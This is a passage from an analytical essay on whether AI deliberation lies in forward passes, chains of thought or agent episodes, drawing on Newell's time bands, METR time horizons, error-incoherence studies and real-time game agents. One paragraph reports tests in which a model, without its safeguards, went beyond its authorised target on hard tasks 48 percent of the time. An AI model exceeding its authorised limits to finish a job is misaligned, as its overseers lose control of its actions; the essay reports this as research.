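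However, only one of the five well-known agents that Sumers and colleagues classified used the whole cycle. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and compares them, had separate steps for proposing, evaluating and selecting. In three others, the model only proposed an action, and the program carried it out. The fifth, the robot controller SayCan, evaluated a fixed list of actions. If an agent only proposes, any comparison of alternatives has to happen in the model's chain of thought before it names the action.

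### What agents have and what they lack

The Soar researcher John Laird and two colleagues compare language agents with older architectures in more detail in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025). They look for solutions that recur in systems built by different groups, and find many of them in language agents too, including several kinds of long-term memory, the division of a goal into smaller goals, and a basic cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They also find gaps, and the gap in commitment is a serious problem for the view that episodes deliberate.

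In Soar and in belief-desire-intention architectures, a choice goes through three stages. The system generates candidates, commits to one, and may later reconsider it, either keeping it, making it a candidate again or removing it. Reconsideration lets the system commit to a plan and still change it later. Ordinary software has only two stages, storing an item and later erasing it.

ReAct, an early agent design that many later ones build on, has the model write a thought about the problem, take an action, and read the result. Wray and colleagues observe that ReAct never explicitly commits to anything, and they leave open whether a commitment step would improve its results. They also report that chat models tend not to make major changes of direction once they have started writing, and that language models on their own do not reliably withdraw earlier conclusions. An agent may write a plan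 into its notes, which is a kind of commitment, but ReAct's loop does not require it to check whether the plan still holds.

Memory retrieval can also lack deliberation. Generative Agents, a simulation in which language agents live in a small village, stores what each villager observes and periodically adds reflections such as "Klaus worked in the lab all day". It retrieves these memories automatically, by recency, importance and relevance. A villager can't set out to remember something by thinking of cues, the way a person retraces the morning to find lost keys.

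The other underused pattern is knowledge compilation. When Soar resolves an impasse, it stores the result as a new rule, which fires the next time the situation comes up. On Newell's scale, this turns several seconds of deliberation into part of a single deliberate act. Agents have only partial versions of this mechanism. Reflexion saves its reflections on a failed attempt, which help when it retries the same task but hardly help on a different one. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, saves working skills as program code. Of the systems Wray's group found, ExpeL comes closest because it draws more general lessons from its attempts, but only in a separate training stage. An agent without such a mechanism has to deliberate again each time the same problem comes up, unless its developers retrain the model.

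*Bridging Generative Networks with the Common Model of Cognition* (West, Eckler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a central set of if-then rules control the system instead. These rules keep track of the task, and one fires every 50 milliseconds. Generative networks for vision, language, emotion and so on predict what information will be useful and put their predictions in a shared store. Smaller sets of rules then select from that store what to pass to the central rules.

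They compare this to a person using ChatGPT. The person writes a prompt, reads the reply, and accepts it, edits it or asks again. The person does the reasoning and ChatGPT does the predicting. West and colleagues argue that cognition needs decisions as well as predictions, and that rules provide the decisions because a rule either matches the situation or doesn't. For example, someone who meets an animal that could be a large dog or a small bear will either approach it or keep away, rather than blend the two.

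If developers built agents like this, deliberation would clearly take place among the central rules, and forward passes and chains of thought would only supply them with material. But in most of the agents that Sumers and colleagues surveyed, a fairly simple program surrounds the model, and the model makes the decisions. West's group also wrote when they could cite evidence that language models were poor at formal reasoning. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It is now harder to justify a separate reasoner on the grounds that models reason poorly, although rules might still be a good way to make an agent keep its commitments.

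### One coding episode

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop promises a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but a customer who spent exactly 100 euros didn't get one. The example model, writing 60 tokens per second, works on the problem as an agent. Running the tests takes 20 seconds, and the other tools respond at once.

| Round | What the agent does | What comes back | Tokens | Time |
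|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | The test for an order of exactly 100 euros fails | 60 | 21 s |
| 2 | Searches the code for "discount" | A function that compares the order with a limit | 60 | 1 s |
| 3 | Weighs two possible fixes and edits the function | The file is saved | 600 | 10 s |
| 4 | Runs the tests | The discount works, but a test for shipping costs now fails | 60 | 21 s |
| 5 | Undoes the edit and changes only the discount code | The file is saved | 480 | 8 s |
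| 6 | Runs the tests | Everything passes | 60 | 21 s |
| 7 | Reports what it did | (none) | 120 | 2 s |

At the start of round 5, the model could either undo its edit or change the shipping code as well. Generating the token that determines which it does is a deliberate act and takes 17 milliseconds. Most other tokens in the episode only spell out a decision the model has already made.

An edit and the test that checks it form a unit task, like a typist's correcting a word and looking at the result. The two pairs, rounds 3 to 4 and rounds 5 to 6, take 31 and 29 seconds, just short enough for Newell's ten-second row. The whole episode is a task both because it takes 84 seconds and because it is made up of unit tasks. Slower tests would move all of these up the table, even if the agent did no more thinking.

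Deliberation happens twice. In round 3, the model compares two fixes in its written reasoning before it changes anything. Between rounds 3 and 6, it tries one fix, gets a failed test, and replaces the fix with another. The second deliberation needs the loop because the model lacks the information that the shipping code uses the same function.

It is less clear whether the episode as a whole deliberated. The model made every selection in a forward pass and every comparison in its written reasoning. The outer program only started the tests and pasted their output into the text, like a clerk fetching documents for a judge who is deliberating. In this small case, the episode looks like one long chain of thought that receives new facts along the way. A chain of thought can also deliberate without tools, as when the model backs out of a dead end in the jug puzzle, so the episode isn't the smallest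 unit that deliberates.

The view does better on large jobs. Suppose an agent spends an hour on one approach, finds that it fails, and writes a note explaining why. The program then clears the text to make room, and in a new call the model reads the note and tries something else. No single chain of thought contains both attempts, and the comparison between them depends on the note, so only the whole episode contains the complete search. For jobs like this, an account that stops at the chain of thought would leave out part of the deliberation.

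### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of how large a job an agent can handle is METR's time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. They first timed experts on a collection of tasks, then let the models try the same ones. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50 percent. With time on a logarithmic scale, one can write the curve as

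chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (human time ÷ horizon)ᵇ)

where b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. A task exactly as long as the horizon gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50 percent. METR also reports a stricter horizon at 80 percent. If b were 1, that would be a quarter of the ordinary one.

Kwa's group put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In March 2026 Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as an optimistic figure. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra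 can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

So the horizon rises by about one row of Newell's table per year. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need for the work, not the time the agent takes, so its growth doesn't show that agents themselves are moving from the cognitive band through the rational band and into the social. A model that wrote its tokens twice as fast would have the same horizon. Forty hours of work is 144,000 seconds, which by duration alone would belong to the social band, even though one expert could do it alone.

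The horizon therefore measures difficulty, and only approximately. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, Cotra reports a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wider than a row of Newell's table.

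Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to study how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it grows steadily with the logarithm of human time. It therefore rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Newell's rational band begins at about two minutes, and Fithian's result suggests that the first part of that band isn't a meaningful division for AI.

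Horizons on real work look far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Faisal reports that, at 80 percent success, Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes of human work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam placed the models on METR's scale using a general capability score, and acknowledges the objections that the score may not suit this purpose and that some real tasks may be impossible, but these objections would have to account for a very large gap.

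One likely reason for the gap bears on the view that the world corrects an agent. Such correction works best when the result is clear, as with a failing test. METR's update added tasks without such clear results. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best design, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and most human times in the new collection are estimates. Still, on such tasks an agent can run for hours without learning that its approach is wrong.

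### Whether more time makes behaviour more goal-governed

Newell expected that when a system has more time, its behaviour reflects its goals and knowledge more and reveals less about its underlying mechanisms. If the same holds for AI, an agent's behaviour should become easier to predict from its goal as the agent gets more steps. The most direct evidence comes from a study of how models fail.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

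error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Suppose two coding agents both pass half of the tests on average. The first passes the same half every time, so its error is all bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second passes each test in half of its attempts. Its average result on each test is 0.5 where it should be 1, which gives a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25. Half its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. An observer could explain the first agent's failures by a wrong goal or missing knowledge, but neither would explain the second agent's failures.

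The study covered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned or how many actions they took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting.

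Questions that take longer attempts tend to be harder, so difficulty alone could explain why errors on them are more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question, separating those with more reasoning or more actions than the median from the rest. The two groups scored about equally well, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. They suggest that small random deviations accumulate over a long sequence unless something corrects them.

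The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Error-incoherence rose with every step. Larger models got closer to the minimum, but bias shrank faster than variance, so these models learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail less consistently, although this trend was noisy.

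Longer sequences produced failures that goals and knowledge explain less well, which seems to contradict Newell, but another part of the same study gives him some support. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, performance improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This tests his claim more closely, because he was talking about a system that has more time available, whereas an attempt that happens to run long may do so because the model got stuck. The budget had a much smaller effect than natural length, so the support for Newell is weak, but the natural differences in length don't refute him.

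The measure also covers only failures. An agent that passes every test in 95 percent of its attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.95, but its goal predicts nearly everything it does. An agent's errors can become less coherent while its behavior overall becomes more goal-governed, if the errors become rare enough.

Combining several attempts also made failures more consistent. The researchers had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't go back and take the action again. Software is a partial exception. The agent in the discount example undid its first edit after a test failed, and the test provided the kind of correction that the longer sequences in the study may have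 lacked.

A stronger challenge to Newell would be a system that gets worse when it has more time. Hägele and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 in which accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Those studies don't separate consistent errors from scattered ones. A fifth found that overthinking makes answers more variable, but it lengthened the reasoning artificially by inserting tokens. Since larger reasoning budgets improved performance in Hägele's own experiments, extra reasoning evidently helps on some tasks and harms on others. Newell's claim assumes that a system uses spare time to apply more knowledge, and a model that uses it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one doesn't meet that assumption.

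The models in these experiments date from 2025, and results from newer agents differ somewhat. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of everyday computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. The newer agent scored higher in less time, so running time is a poor guide to how well an agent pursues its goal when the models differ. Newell's claim is about giving the same system more time, which this comparison does not test.

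OpenAI also tests whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its normal safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that breaks its limits to finish a job doesn't fit that expectation well, because its behaviour makes sense given the goal. The difference between the two models also suggests that training can matter more to this kind of failure than the length of the episode.

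Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes the boldest claim about long runs, that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single agent thread. Writing one billion tokens at the example model's speed would take 193 days, so most of the tokens must be text that the model read, often the same text repeatedly. The claim is an impression from using more than 20 billion tokens in practice, with no comparison between short and long runs, so it can't establish whether errors accumulate. It does make it less likely that agents inevitably lose coherence after a certain length.

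### Teams of agents and the social band

A team of agents belongs to Newell's social band because it has several members, however quickly it works. Newell doubted that a knowledge-level description would fit a group, because so little information passes between its members.

AI agents can partly escape this limit. Two copies of the same model compute the same keys and values from the same text, so one agent can give another its entire working memory by passing on a file, which people cannot do. If the agents only exchange messages, the limit returns. At 17 bits per token and 60 tokens per second, the example model can send at most about 1,000 bits per second, far less than one layer passes to the next.

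Even unlimited communication might not turn a team into one system. Suppose every agent notices the same flaw in the code and leaves it for someone else to fix. The team contains this knowledge and has the goal of delivering working software, so Newell's principle of rationality would predict that it fixes the flaw, but it doesn't. More messages wouldn't help, because every agent already knows about the flaw. The team lacks a link between knowing about a problem and having the job of solving it. Making one agent responsible for flaws could supply that link, and the team would then behave more like a single system with goals.

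Some teams of agents may not be social in Newell's sense. Latent.Space describes GPT-6 Astra directing subagents and judging their work. If one agent sets the goal, assigns the parts and decides what to keep, the team resembles Soar's subgoals more than a committee, and a single agent could have done the subagents' work in sequence. The coordinator then has the same job as the model in the discount example, except that it reads other agents' reports instead of test results.

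## The view that clock time is the wrong measure

Three competing views place an AI system's deliberation in the forward pass, the chain of thought or the agent episode. A fourth view is that duration can't settle where a system deliberates. A computer can run the same computation quickly or slowly. If the slow run deliberates, so does the fast one, because it weighs the same options and rejects the same ones. What makes a process deliberation must therefore be something both runs share, which rules out their duration.

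### One chain at several speeds

Suppose the example model writes a chain of 10,000 tokens in which it tries one approach to a problem, finds a mistake and switches to another. At 60 tokens per second, this takes 167 seconds. A faster system that runs the same weights at 2,000 tokens per second takes 5 seconds. If both systems do the arithmetic identically and use the same random numbers, they write the same text.

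| How the chain runs | Start to finish | Nearest row in Newell's table | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens per second | 5 s | 10 seconds | Cognitive |
| 60 tokens per second | 167 s | Minutes | Rational |
| One token per minute | 7 days | Weeks | Social |
| 60 tokens per second, with a week's pause halfway | 7 days | Weeks | Social |

An operator can easily create the pause by saving the text after token 5,000 and switching the machine off. A week later, the program loads the text, recomputes the keys and values, and runs the next pass. That pass has the same input it would have had a week earlier, so it produces the same scores. A person who waits a week before making a decision may forget an argument, hear some news or calm down. Nothing like that happens to the model while the machine is off, so the delay doesn't turn its chain into a social process.

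Someone who wants to keep clock time as the measure could subtract idle time. That would bring the paused chain back to 167 seconds, but it wouldn't help with the chain that runs at one token per minute on a very slow machine. Subtracting idle time also requires knowing when the steps of the computation take place, and anyone who knows that can examine the steps themselves.

In practice, different chips round numbers slightly differently. This can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and therefore the rest of the chain. The fast system might then miss the mistake that the slow one found, but only because of the rounding, which could just as easily favour the fast system.

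### Duration as a property of the hardware

The philosophical basis for this view predates language models. As the philosopher Weiskopf (2004) explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished individual mental events from their types. When someone divides 256 by 16 in their head, that event takes some number of seconds, but dividing 256 by 16, as a type of mental event, has no duration. Pylyshyn's position implies that the type would have no duration even if every possible brain and machine took equally long to do the division, because the duration would still belong to whatever carried it out.

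A Turing machine is the clearest case, because its program determines the order of its states but not how long it spends in each. Those durations are undefined until someone builds the machine.

Pylyshyn still valued reaction times as evidence. If two procedures give the same answers but one takes more steps on certain inputs, slower responses to those inputs can show which procedure a person uses. Sternberg's letter experiment used reaction times this way, and its conclusions rested on the finding that each extra letter added the same amount of time. If people's neurons ran ten times as fast, each letter would add 4 milliseconds instead of 40, and psychologists could draw the same conclusions about the comparisons.

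### Where Newell's seconds came from

Newell's durations followed from slow neurons and an impatient world. His real-time constraint is one case of a general ratio:

steps available = time the world allows ÷ time per step

For people, this comes to about 100 neural-circuit steps. If neurons were ten times as fast, a circuit would take 1 millisecond, a deliberate act 10 milliseconds and a unit task 1 second. Every level would move down one row, but the levels would stay in the same order, because a process can't finish before the parts it has to wait for.

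Faster circuits would not speed up the rest of the world. A glass would take just as long to fall, so a thousand circuit steps would fit into the second that Newell allowed for a response. That would leave room for three levels above the circuit instead of two, and a person could weigh a few options before grabbing the glass.

The example model runs 4,800 layers in sequence each second when it generates 60 tokens per second, and 160,000 when it generates 2,000 tokens per second. Its tokens still make up sentences and its sentences make up chains, so Newell's order of levels carries over. His durations don't, because he derived them from the speed of biological neurons. The model has no such neurons, so there is no reason to expect a token to take 100 milliseconds.

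Weiskopf interprets the real-time constraint similarly. On his reading, Newell used facts about neurons to narrow down the possible structures of cognition, but did not make time part of the structure.

### Marr's levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed another way to divide up the study of minds, based on three kinds of question. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The last column of the table applies it to the shell game.

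| Marr's level | Question | What researchers examine in a language model | In the shell game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would the ideal solution be? | The training objective | Which cup is the ball under? |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and processes approximate the solution? | Systematic errors, similarity judgments | Follow the ball, or merge the swaps in pairs |
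| Implementation | What physically carries this out? | Artificial neurons and circuits | The units and weights that do the following or merging |

None of these levels includes clock time. Ku and colleagues list reaction times among the tools psychologists use to study human algorithms, but their corresponding list for language models has no measure of time. Even their implementation level goes no lower than the artificial neurons, so it leaves out the chip that determines the speed.

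One example shows how much researchers can explain without timing. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time if the answer was 30, but only 17 percent of the time if the answer was 29. The likely reason is that the model learned to predict text, and 30 is more common in text than 29. This explanation doesn't depend on how many tokens the model produces per second.

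However, Marr's levels don't identify which AI step involves deliberation, because all three of his questions apply equally well to a forward pass, a chain of thought or an agent episode. Newell's levels are layers of parts and wholes, while Marr's are different descriptions of the same thing. Marr's scheme therefore supports the claim that explanations don't need to refer to seconds, but recognising deliberation still requires Newell's two questions about selection and revision.

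### Dennett on keeping up with the world

The main objection to ignoring speed is that a mind has to deal with events as they happen. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Dennett (1987) calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence. He begins with the two-dimensional creatures of the novel *Flatland*. Someone had objected that they couldn't have brains, because in a flat brain even five parts can't all be connected to one another without wires crossing. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The flat brain could compute anything an ordinary one can, but more slowly, and a creature that can't work out in time what is happening around it isn't intelligent in practice.

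He makes the same point with two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other and built, say, from beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the faster one runs quickly enough to steer a body through the real world.

Dennett thought electronic computers might never keep up with a brain, though he called this speculative. If neurons used fast molecular chemistry to process information, even a very fast chip might be unable to simulate them in real time. This possibility matters less for conversation now that language models write faster than people speak without simulating any neurons. His more general argument doesn't depend on the biology.

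That argument concerns relative speed, as he points out himself. If everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. Moved back to our world, it would be helpless. Dennett's requirement for an AI system is therefore that it reach a decision while the situation is still as it was, or close enough for the decision to be useful:

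time to decide ≤ time before the situation changes too much

The 167-second chain is quick enough for a mathematics problem, but even the 5-second version is too slow for a car approaching a junction. In a game of chess by post, the chain with the week's pause might be quick enough.

This shows that speed matters to intelligent action, but it gives less reason to count speed as part of deliberation. A general who works out an excellent plan an hour after the battle has still deliberated. The plan is useless because it is late, but calling it late assumes that the general went through a process of planning.

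### Van Gelder on time within cognition

In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder and Robert Port raised a more radical objection. They argued that cognition is the continuous change of interacting quantities, more like the motion of the planets than the running of a program. Differential equations can describe how fast these quantities change and how they affect one another. A list of computing steps gives only their order and leaves out their timing, which van Gelder and Port considered essential.

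Weiskopf describes an experiment by Scott Kelso that illustrates their approach. People wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low rates they can move the fingers either in phase or in opposite phase. Above a certain rate, they suddenly switch to one strongly preferred pattern. Kelso's model explains the switch using the rate of movement, without assuming an internal instruction to change. In this case, moving faster changes the pattern of movement, which seems to contradict the claim that speed doesn't matter.

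The example is weaker than it looks, because the metronome speeds up while the nerves and muscles stay the same. If everything in a system slows down together, a differential equation keeps its pattern. Suppose a quantity x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x)

A copy that follows

dy/dt = f(y) ÷ 10

from the same starting point passes through exactly the same states in the same order and takes ten times as long. If Kelso's subjects had nerves, muscles and a metronome that all ran at a tenth of the speed, their fingers would switch at a tenth of the original rate. Relative rates are essential to the model, but the number of seconds isn't.

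Weiskopf separates two claims in the argument from time. The first is that a thinker is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. He objects that many physical changes in a brain, such as a chemical drifting a tiny distance, may not change what the person is thinking. The second, more plausible claim is that timing always affects how a cognitive system operates. Weiskopf accepts that timing matters to a creature's success but denies that it must therefore define the creature's mental states. He also points out that Decision Field Theory, which van Gelder presented as a leading example of the dynamical approach, has a parameter for how long each comparison takes, which researchers set by fitting the model to data. Someone who adds timings to a step-by-step model does the same.

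An AI system would fit van Gelder's description only if it had quantities that kept changing while it thought, at rates that affected the result, and if it responded to its surroundings throughout. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't fit, because the model takes in nothing new during a pass, and even a week's delay between two passes doesn't affect the result. If all cognition had to fit the description, a chain of thought wouldn't count as cognition at any speed. But van Gelder applied his hypothesis only to people and other natural agents, and left open whether digital computers could have cognition of another kind.

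### Deadlines that belong to the task

Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, take a position between Pylyshyn's and van Gelder's. They argue that some ordinary digital computations can't be separated from their timing. Their example is Pac-Man on the Atari 2600 games console. The console didn't have enough memory to store a whole picture, so the program had to produce each line while the television was drawing it. The television drew a line every 63.6 millionths of a second. Partway across, the program had to change the settings for the second half of the line, and doing this too early was as bad as doing it too late. The tight schedule is also why the dots that Pac-Man eats are rectangles in this version.

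A program that produced the right pictures at the wrong moments would not have been a working Pac-Man. Ritchie and Klein conclude that timing is part of what such a system has to get right. They apply this even to Marr's computational level, because for Marr that level includes why a system computes what it does. A cash register and a jet's automatic landing system might both add two numbers, but the landing system has to do it in time to land the plane.

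Engineers distinguish deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline is a complete failure, as when a walking robot corrects its balance too late and falls. A result that misses a firm deadline is worthless, but an occasional miss does no harm, as when a forecast of a race arrives after the race. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value gradually, as a late reply in conversation does. A mathematics problem may have no deadline.

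Timing can therefore be part of a task even when it isn't part of deliberation. One run of a chain of thought may complete the task while an identical run fails because it finishes too late. The deadline also comes from outside the computer. Pac-Man's was 63.6 microseconds because television engineers had chosen that figure, and a different television standard would have set a different deadline.

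### Agents in a world that doesn't wait

Most tests of AI agents leave out this kind of pressure, because a code repository or a web page usually stays the same while the model reasons. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three games that keep changing while the model reasons. In one, the player crosses a road full of cars, and in another, the player steers a snake towards apples that soon disappear. In the third, two cooks share a kitchen. Each game moves on after the agent generates a fixed number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game uses a default, such as continuing in the same direction.

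One agent used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to plan at length. With 32,000 tokens per move it scored 0.92 out of 1 on average, and with 4,000 it scored 0.05. It often planned from a position that no longer existed. In one game it correctly worked out that the nearest apple was a trap, but the snake had moved while it was reasoning. A second agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. It always answered in time, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

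The best design, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 kept planning while V3 read R1's unfinished reasoning, looked at the latest position and chose a move before the deadline. As time pressure rose, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Wen and colleagues also checked their token clock against real time. Running time rose almost linearly with the number of tokens, at about 0.047 seconds per token. They then ran the games in real time with six minutes per move, enough for about 8,000 tokens. The planning agent scored 0.12 in the road game, 0.04 in the snake game and 0.00 in the kitchen game, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 respectively.

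Six minutes falls in Newell's rational band, where a person has time to apply whatever they know. A person with six minutes per move would find these games very easy, but the planning agent failed because its thinking took longer than that. A system that writes 2,000 tokens per second would produce 8,000 tokens in 4 seconds, so the agents should get similar scores on it in a game that moved every 4 seconds. Their performance is predicted by the ratio of thinking time to move time rather than by the duration of a move.

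In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent can learn to manage its own time. They trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on Snake and on Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. One version of the model trained in a game that waited for every move. Another had a fixed limit on its reasoning before each action. A third trained in a moving game that started slowly and sped up, and it saw each new position while it was still reasoning. The table shows how often each version won a Frogger variant it had not trained on, in which the frog must cross the road and come back.

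| Tokens before the game moves | Trained in a waiting game | Fixed reasoning limit | Trained under rising pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The causes of failure are more informative than the scores. The researchers counted a loss as a logic error if the agent made a bad move, and as a real-time error if it lost because it hadn't moved. The agent trained in a game that waits for each move lost only through real-time errors, at every speed. At 50 tokens this is weak evidence about its judgment, since it rarely managed to act at all. At 400 it won about half of its games and still never made a bad move. It seems to have reasoned well but too slowly to keep the frog from being hit by a car.

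The agent with a fixed limit always moved in time, and all its losses came from logic errors. Only the third agent learned to keep both late moves and logic errors fairly low, by using more tokens when waiting was safe and fewer when it wasn't.

Faster hardware alone could help the agent trained in a game that waits for its moves win more often in one that doesn't. Suppose the game instead changes every 0.83 seconds. At 60 tokens per second, the agent can generate about 50 tokens before each change and should win almost no games. At 480 tokens per second, it can generate about 400 and should win about half, with the same weights and the same way of reasoning. This example puts numbers on Dennett's argument about the two machines.

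These games are simple, and Schneider and colleagues tested only one small model and measured time in tokens. Their training method also requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible only in a simulation. AgileThinker did much worse in their tests than in Wen's, but the conditions were very different. Schneider's games allowed at most 400 tokens per move, a tenth of what Wen's games allowed under the highest pressure.

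Agents also have difficulty managing time because they are poor at predicting how fast they will work. Coding agents usually overestimate how long they will take to finish a job, often several times over, probably in part because most of their training text about programming schedules describes people. They are much better at reporting how long a finished job took, especially if they can check a clock. The network receives each token's position in the text but not the time the model wrote it, so an agent cannot detect a week's pause unless something in the text indicates the date.

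### Robots with two speeds

Robots constantly face hard deadlines, and some of their designers have divided the work much as AgileThinker does. Helix, a humanoid robot controller that the company Figure announced in February 2025, has two networks. The larger one interprets the scene and the instructions 7 to 9 times per second, or once every 110 to 140 milliseconds. The smaller one turns the larger one's output into movements 200 times per second, or once every 5 milliseconds, so the robot makes about 25 adjustments for each new reading of the scene.

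On Newell's scale, these figures fall in the rows for the deliberate act and the neural circuit. Computer chips don't require this timing. The figures probably fall there because the robot handles the same cups and doors as people do, under the same gravity, which limits how slow its controller can be even though it has no slow neurons. A robot that sorted parcels in slow motion could have a much slower controller.

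The match in timing doesn't show that the larger network deliberates. Each update is one run of the network and selects at most one course of action. To deliberate, the robot would have to compare possible actions over several updates, or reason in text before it moved, while the smaller network kept it from dropping the cup.

### Pace and order

Little reason remains to measure deliberation by absolute duration. Dennett cares about speed relative to events, a dynamical model keeps its pattern when all its rates change together, and the television set the Atari's microsecond timing. In an AI system, one can count the steps directly instead of inferring their number from the time.

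The order of the choices matters as well as their number. At 60 tokens per second, a single model needs 167 seconds to write a chain of 10,000 tokens. Ten thousand copies running in parallel could each write one token of a different text in 17 milliseconds. Together they would make as many choices as the chain does, but none could build on another's result or reject it. A test for deliberation should therefore examine the order of composition, because faster hardware preserves these dependencies while splitting up the work destroys them.

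Pace relative to the environment matters for a different reason. It determines whether deliberation is useful to an agent and limits how much the agent can deliberate before it must act. If describing one possible move takes about 15 tokens, as it did in the jug puzzle, an agent in Frogger can consider about 26 moves in 400 tokens but only three in 50. It would face the same limit on a chip thirty times as fast if the cars also moved thirty times as fast.

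## Whether AI steps match the timing of human thought

Even if deliberation doesn't require a particular duration, human timing could help place AI steps on Newell's scale. If a network's layers go through the same stages as a listener's brain, researchers could assign each layer the time at which the brain reaches that stage. The mapping would then rest on measurement instead of analogy. Likewise, if models write their longest chains of thought on the problems that take people longest, researchers might be able to convert tokens into seconds of human thought.

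### Layers and the brain's response to a word

Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, used recordings from nine epilepsy patients. Surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of the patients' brains for medical reasons, and these pick up changes within tens of milliseconds. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers gave the same text to GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers, and tested how well each layer could predict the patients' brain activity:

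1. Take the numbers that one layer produces for each word, compressed to 50 per word.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts one electrode's signal from these numbers at a fixed lag, such as 200 milliseconds after the word begins.
3. Check the formula on words left out of the fitting.
4. Repeat this for every layer, every electrode and every lag from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it.

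Each layer has a lag at which it predicts best. If the brain goes through the same stages as the network, early layers should predict best at early lags and late layers at later ones. This happened in three of the four regions studied. The correlation between a layer's number and its best lag was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area, 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole. In the fourth region, close to the areas that first process sound, the layers' best lags followed no clear order. Llama 2, a later model with 32 layers, gave similar results.

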